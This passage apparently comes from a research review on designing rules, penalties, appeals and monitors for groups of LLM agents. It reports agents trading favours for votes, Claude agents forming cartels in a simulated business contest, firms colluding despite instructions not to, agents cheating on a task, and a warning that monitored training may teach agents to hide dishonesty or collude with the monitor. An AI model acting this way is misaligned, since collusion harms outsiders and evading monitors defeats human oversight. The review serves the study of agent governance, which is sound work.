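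Agents may find it hard to remove an authority once they have one. In Seyedin's elections, groups running a single model never replaced their first manager, and mixed groups did so in 4 of 48 elections. Challengers split the vote, so the manager could win without a majority. Paying the manager 5 tokens a round also raised the number of models whose agents offered private favours for votes from two of six to five. A fixed term would at least ensure that a bad manager leaves.

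### Rules that agents write themselves

A designer could leave all of these choices to the agents. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan, 2026) compared rules that agents wrote with rules that an evolutionary search produced. In the first case, six agents started without rules, proposed amendments every ten rounds and adopted them by majority vote. In the second, a language model repeatedly varied a set of rules, and a program kept the versions that did best in simulations. The agents had to play under the winning rules and could not change them.

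In the public goods game, the evolved rules required agents to contribute all 10 of their tokens each round and to spend 1 token on punishing anyone who did not. Agents writing their own rules set minimum contributions, redistributed tokens and promoted fairness. In 30 runs across three games, they never proposed that members pay to punish one another.

Only 10 of the 30 runs were in the game where agents could pay to punish, so this is weaker evidence that agents avoid punishment than it may seem. One set of rules also included a 5 percent penalty for low contributions, though Niranjani and colleagues describe such rules as depending on voluntary compliance. They suggest that a self-governing group is reluctant to sanction its own members, but the agents may have had another motive. An overseer removed the poorest player every ten rounds, so any agent that paid to punish moved closer to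 elimination than those that left punishment to others.

The researchers scored each group on productivity, survival and harm, with a maximum of about 0.60. They also changed the number by which the game multiplied contributions, but kept the evolved rules the same:

| Multiplier | No rules | Rules the agents wrote | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
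| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The search had used a multiplier of 1.5, and at that value the evolved rules did best by a wide margin. At 0.75, the group loses a quarter of every token it contributes, yet the rules still made agents contribute everything and punish those that refused. Punishment thus maintained a norm that now harmed the group. Agents that wrote their own rules could see the new multiplier and adapted to it.

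The evolved rules also did better in a resource-gathering and building game, but neither method made a significant difference in a trading game. Niranjani and colleagues suggest combining the methods by starting with evolved rules that agents can amend. The amendment procedure would need its own protection, however, because free riders could otherwise vote to abolish the penalties.

### Waivers and appeals

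If software imposes every penalty automatically, the group needs another way to correct mistakes. When few agents cheat, false accusations can outnumber correct ones. Suppose a monitor checks 100 agents, 2 of which have cheated, and it catches 90 percent of cheats but wrongly accuses 5 percent of honest agents. On average, it accuses 1.8 cheats and 4.9 honest agents, so almost three quarters of the accused are innocent. If the penalty applies only when a second, independent check of the same quality agrees, only 13 percent of the agents penalized are innocent, but about one cheat in five escapes. A second check by the same model on the same evidence would probably repeat the first one's errors.

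An appeal lets an accused agent request a second check and submit new evidence. Neither Bracale Syrnikov's firms nor Ng and Shen's traders could appeal. The traders might have needed to, because the penalty program acted against any agent that completed fewer than two trades in five rounds, even an honest one that had stopped trading to avoid cheats.

The governance graph guarded against hasty suspensions. It blocked 244 requests to suspend a firm because the evidence had not persisted for long enough, and carried out only 12. A system could also hold a fine in reserve until the appeal period ends and return the money if the agent wins. It can't undo a suspension this way, which is a reason to require more evidence before imposing one.

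The members of the group should not have the sole power to waive a penalty, because they may all prefer to forgive after a violation. A person or program that neither benefits from forgiveness nor receives the fine should decide whether to waive it. This recommendation is based on the theory and on the EU's experience with its deficit rules. Nobody seems to have tested it on artificial agents.

Such an authority can decide not to punish for much the same reasons as a human group, for instance because a server failure prevented the agent from complying. It should also consider outsiders, since suspending an agent halfway through paying a company's staff may hurt them. Promises are an even weaker reason for leniency among agents than among governments, because if the decisions are public, every copy of the model can reuse a promise that worked.

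Under the governance graph, firms earn leniency by changing their behaviour. A firm earns one credit after two rounds of improved figures and can spend it to lower its fine by one level. Firms earned 30 credits and spent 24. The comparison between the regimes does not separate the effect of the credits from that of the fines, but the scheme shows how a group can be lenient without making its penalties negotiable.

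### Cases that the rules did not foresee

No list of penalties and exceptions can cover every circumstance. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) prove in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that if a contract cannot distinguish all the circumstances that matter, no common mechanism can eliminate all loss of welfare.

Suppose a contract requires an agent to check a shared file every hour or pay a fine. The check is wasted in hours when nobody has changed the file, but the contract provides no way to identify those hours. A fine large enough to make the agent check when it matters will also make it check when it doesn't. If the contract excuses the agent whenever it claims that the file is unchanged, a selfish agent will always claim this.

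An agent that cared about the others' results as well as its own would look at the file only when checking was useful, even without a fine. Huang and colleagues therefore propose using such "prosocial" agents to complement mechanisms. According to Ng and Shen, adding an instruction to the prompt created agents of this kind. But in Bracale Syrnikov's market, a written instruction not to collude hardly reduced collusion among the firms. An instruction may be enough for small gaps in the rules, where an agent gives up little by following it, but may fail where breaking it is very profitable.

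### Enforcement that serves collusion

A device that enforces agreements among agents can also enforce harmful ones. Two firms that have divided a market could sign a contract that fines either one for producing the other's good. The deterrence condition in Bracale Syrnikov's paper would work as well for this cartel as for the regulator. Tewolde and colleagues urge caution in using their results, since cooperation among agents can come at the expense of everyone else.

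Agents sometimes make such agreements. Claude agents formed illegal cartels in a simulated business contest, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation. In Seyedin's experiment, agents kept only 18 percent of the deals to trade votes for favours that the researchers could trace. With binding contracts, managers could have traded favours for re-election much more reliably, so in some groups the lack of enforcement protects outsiders.

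A designer can limit this danger by letting outsiders read the agents' contracts and by refusing to enforce those that raise prices or hide information from people who have not signed. Another language model could monitor the agents for secret agreements. But the Cooperative AI Foundation warns that if dishonest behaviour still earns a high reward, training agents under such a monitor may teach them to hide that behaviour better or to collude with the monitor.

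Waivers can also help here. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mention that other researchers have considered using leniency for whistleblowers, a human measure against collusion, with agents. If the first member of a cartel to report it escapes the penalty, each member has a reason to expose the others before they expose it. Some of DeepMind's agents cheated and reported the flaw at the same time, so they might have responded to such an offer if someone was reading their reports.
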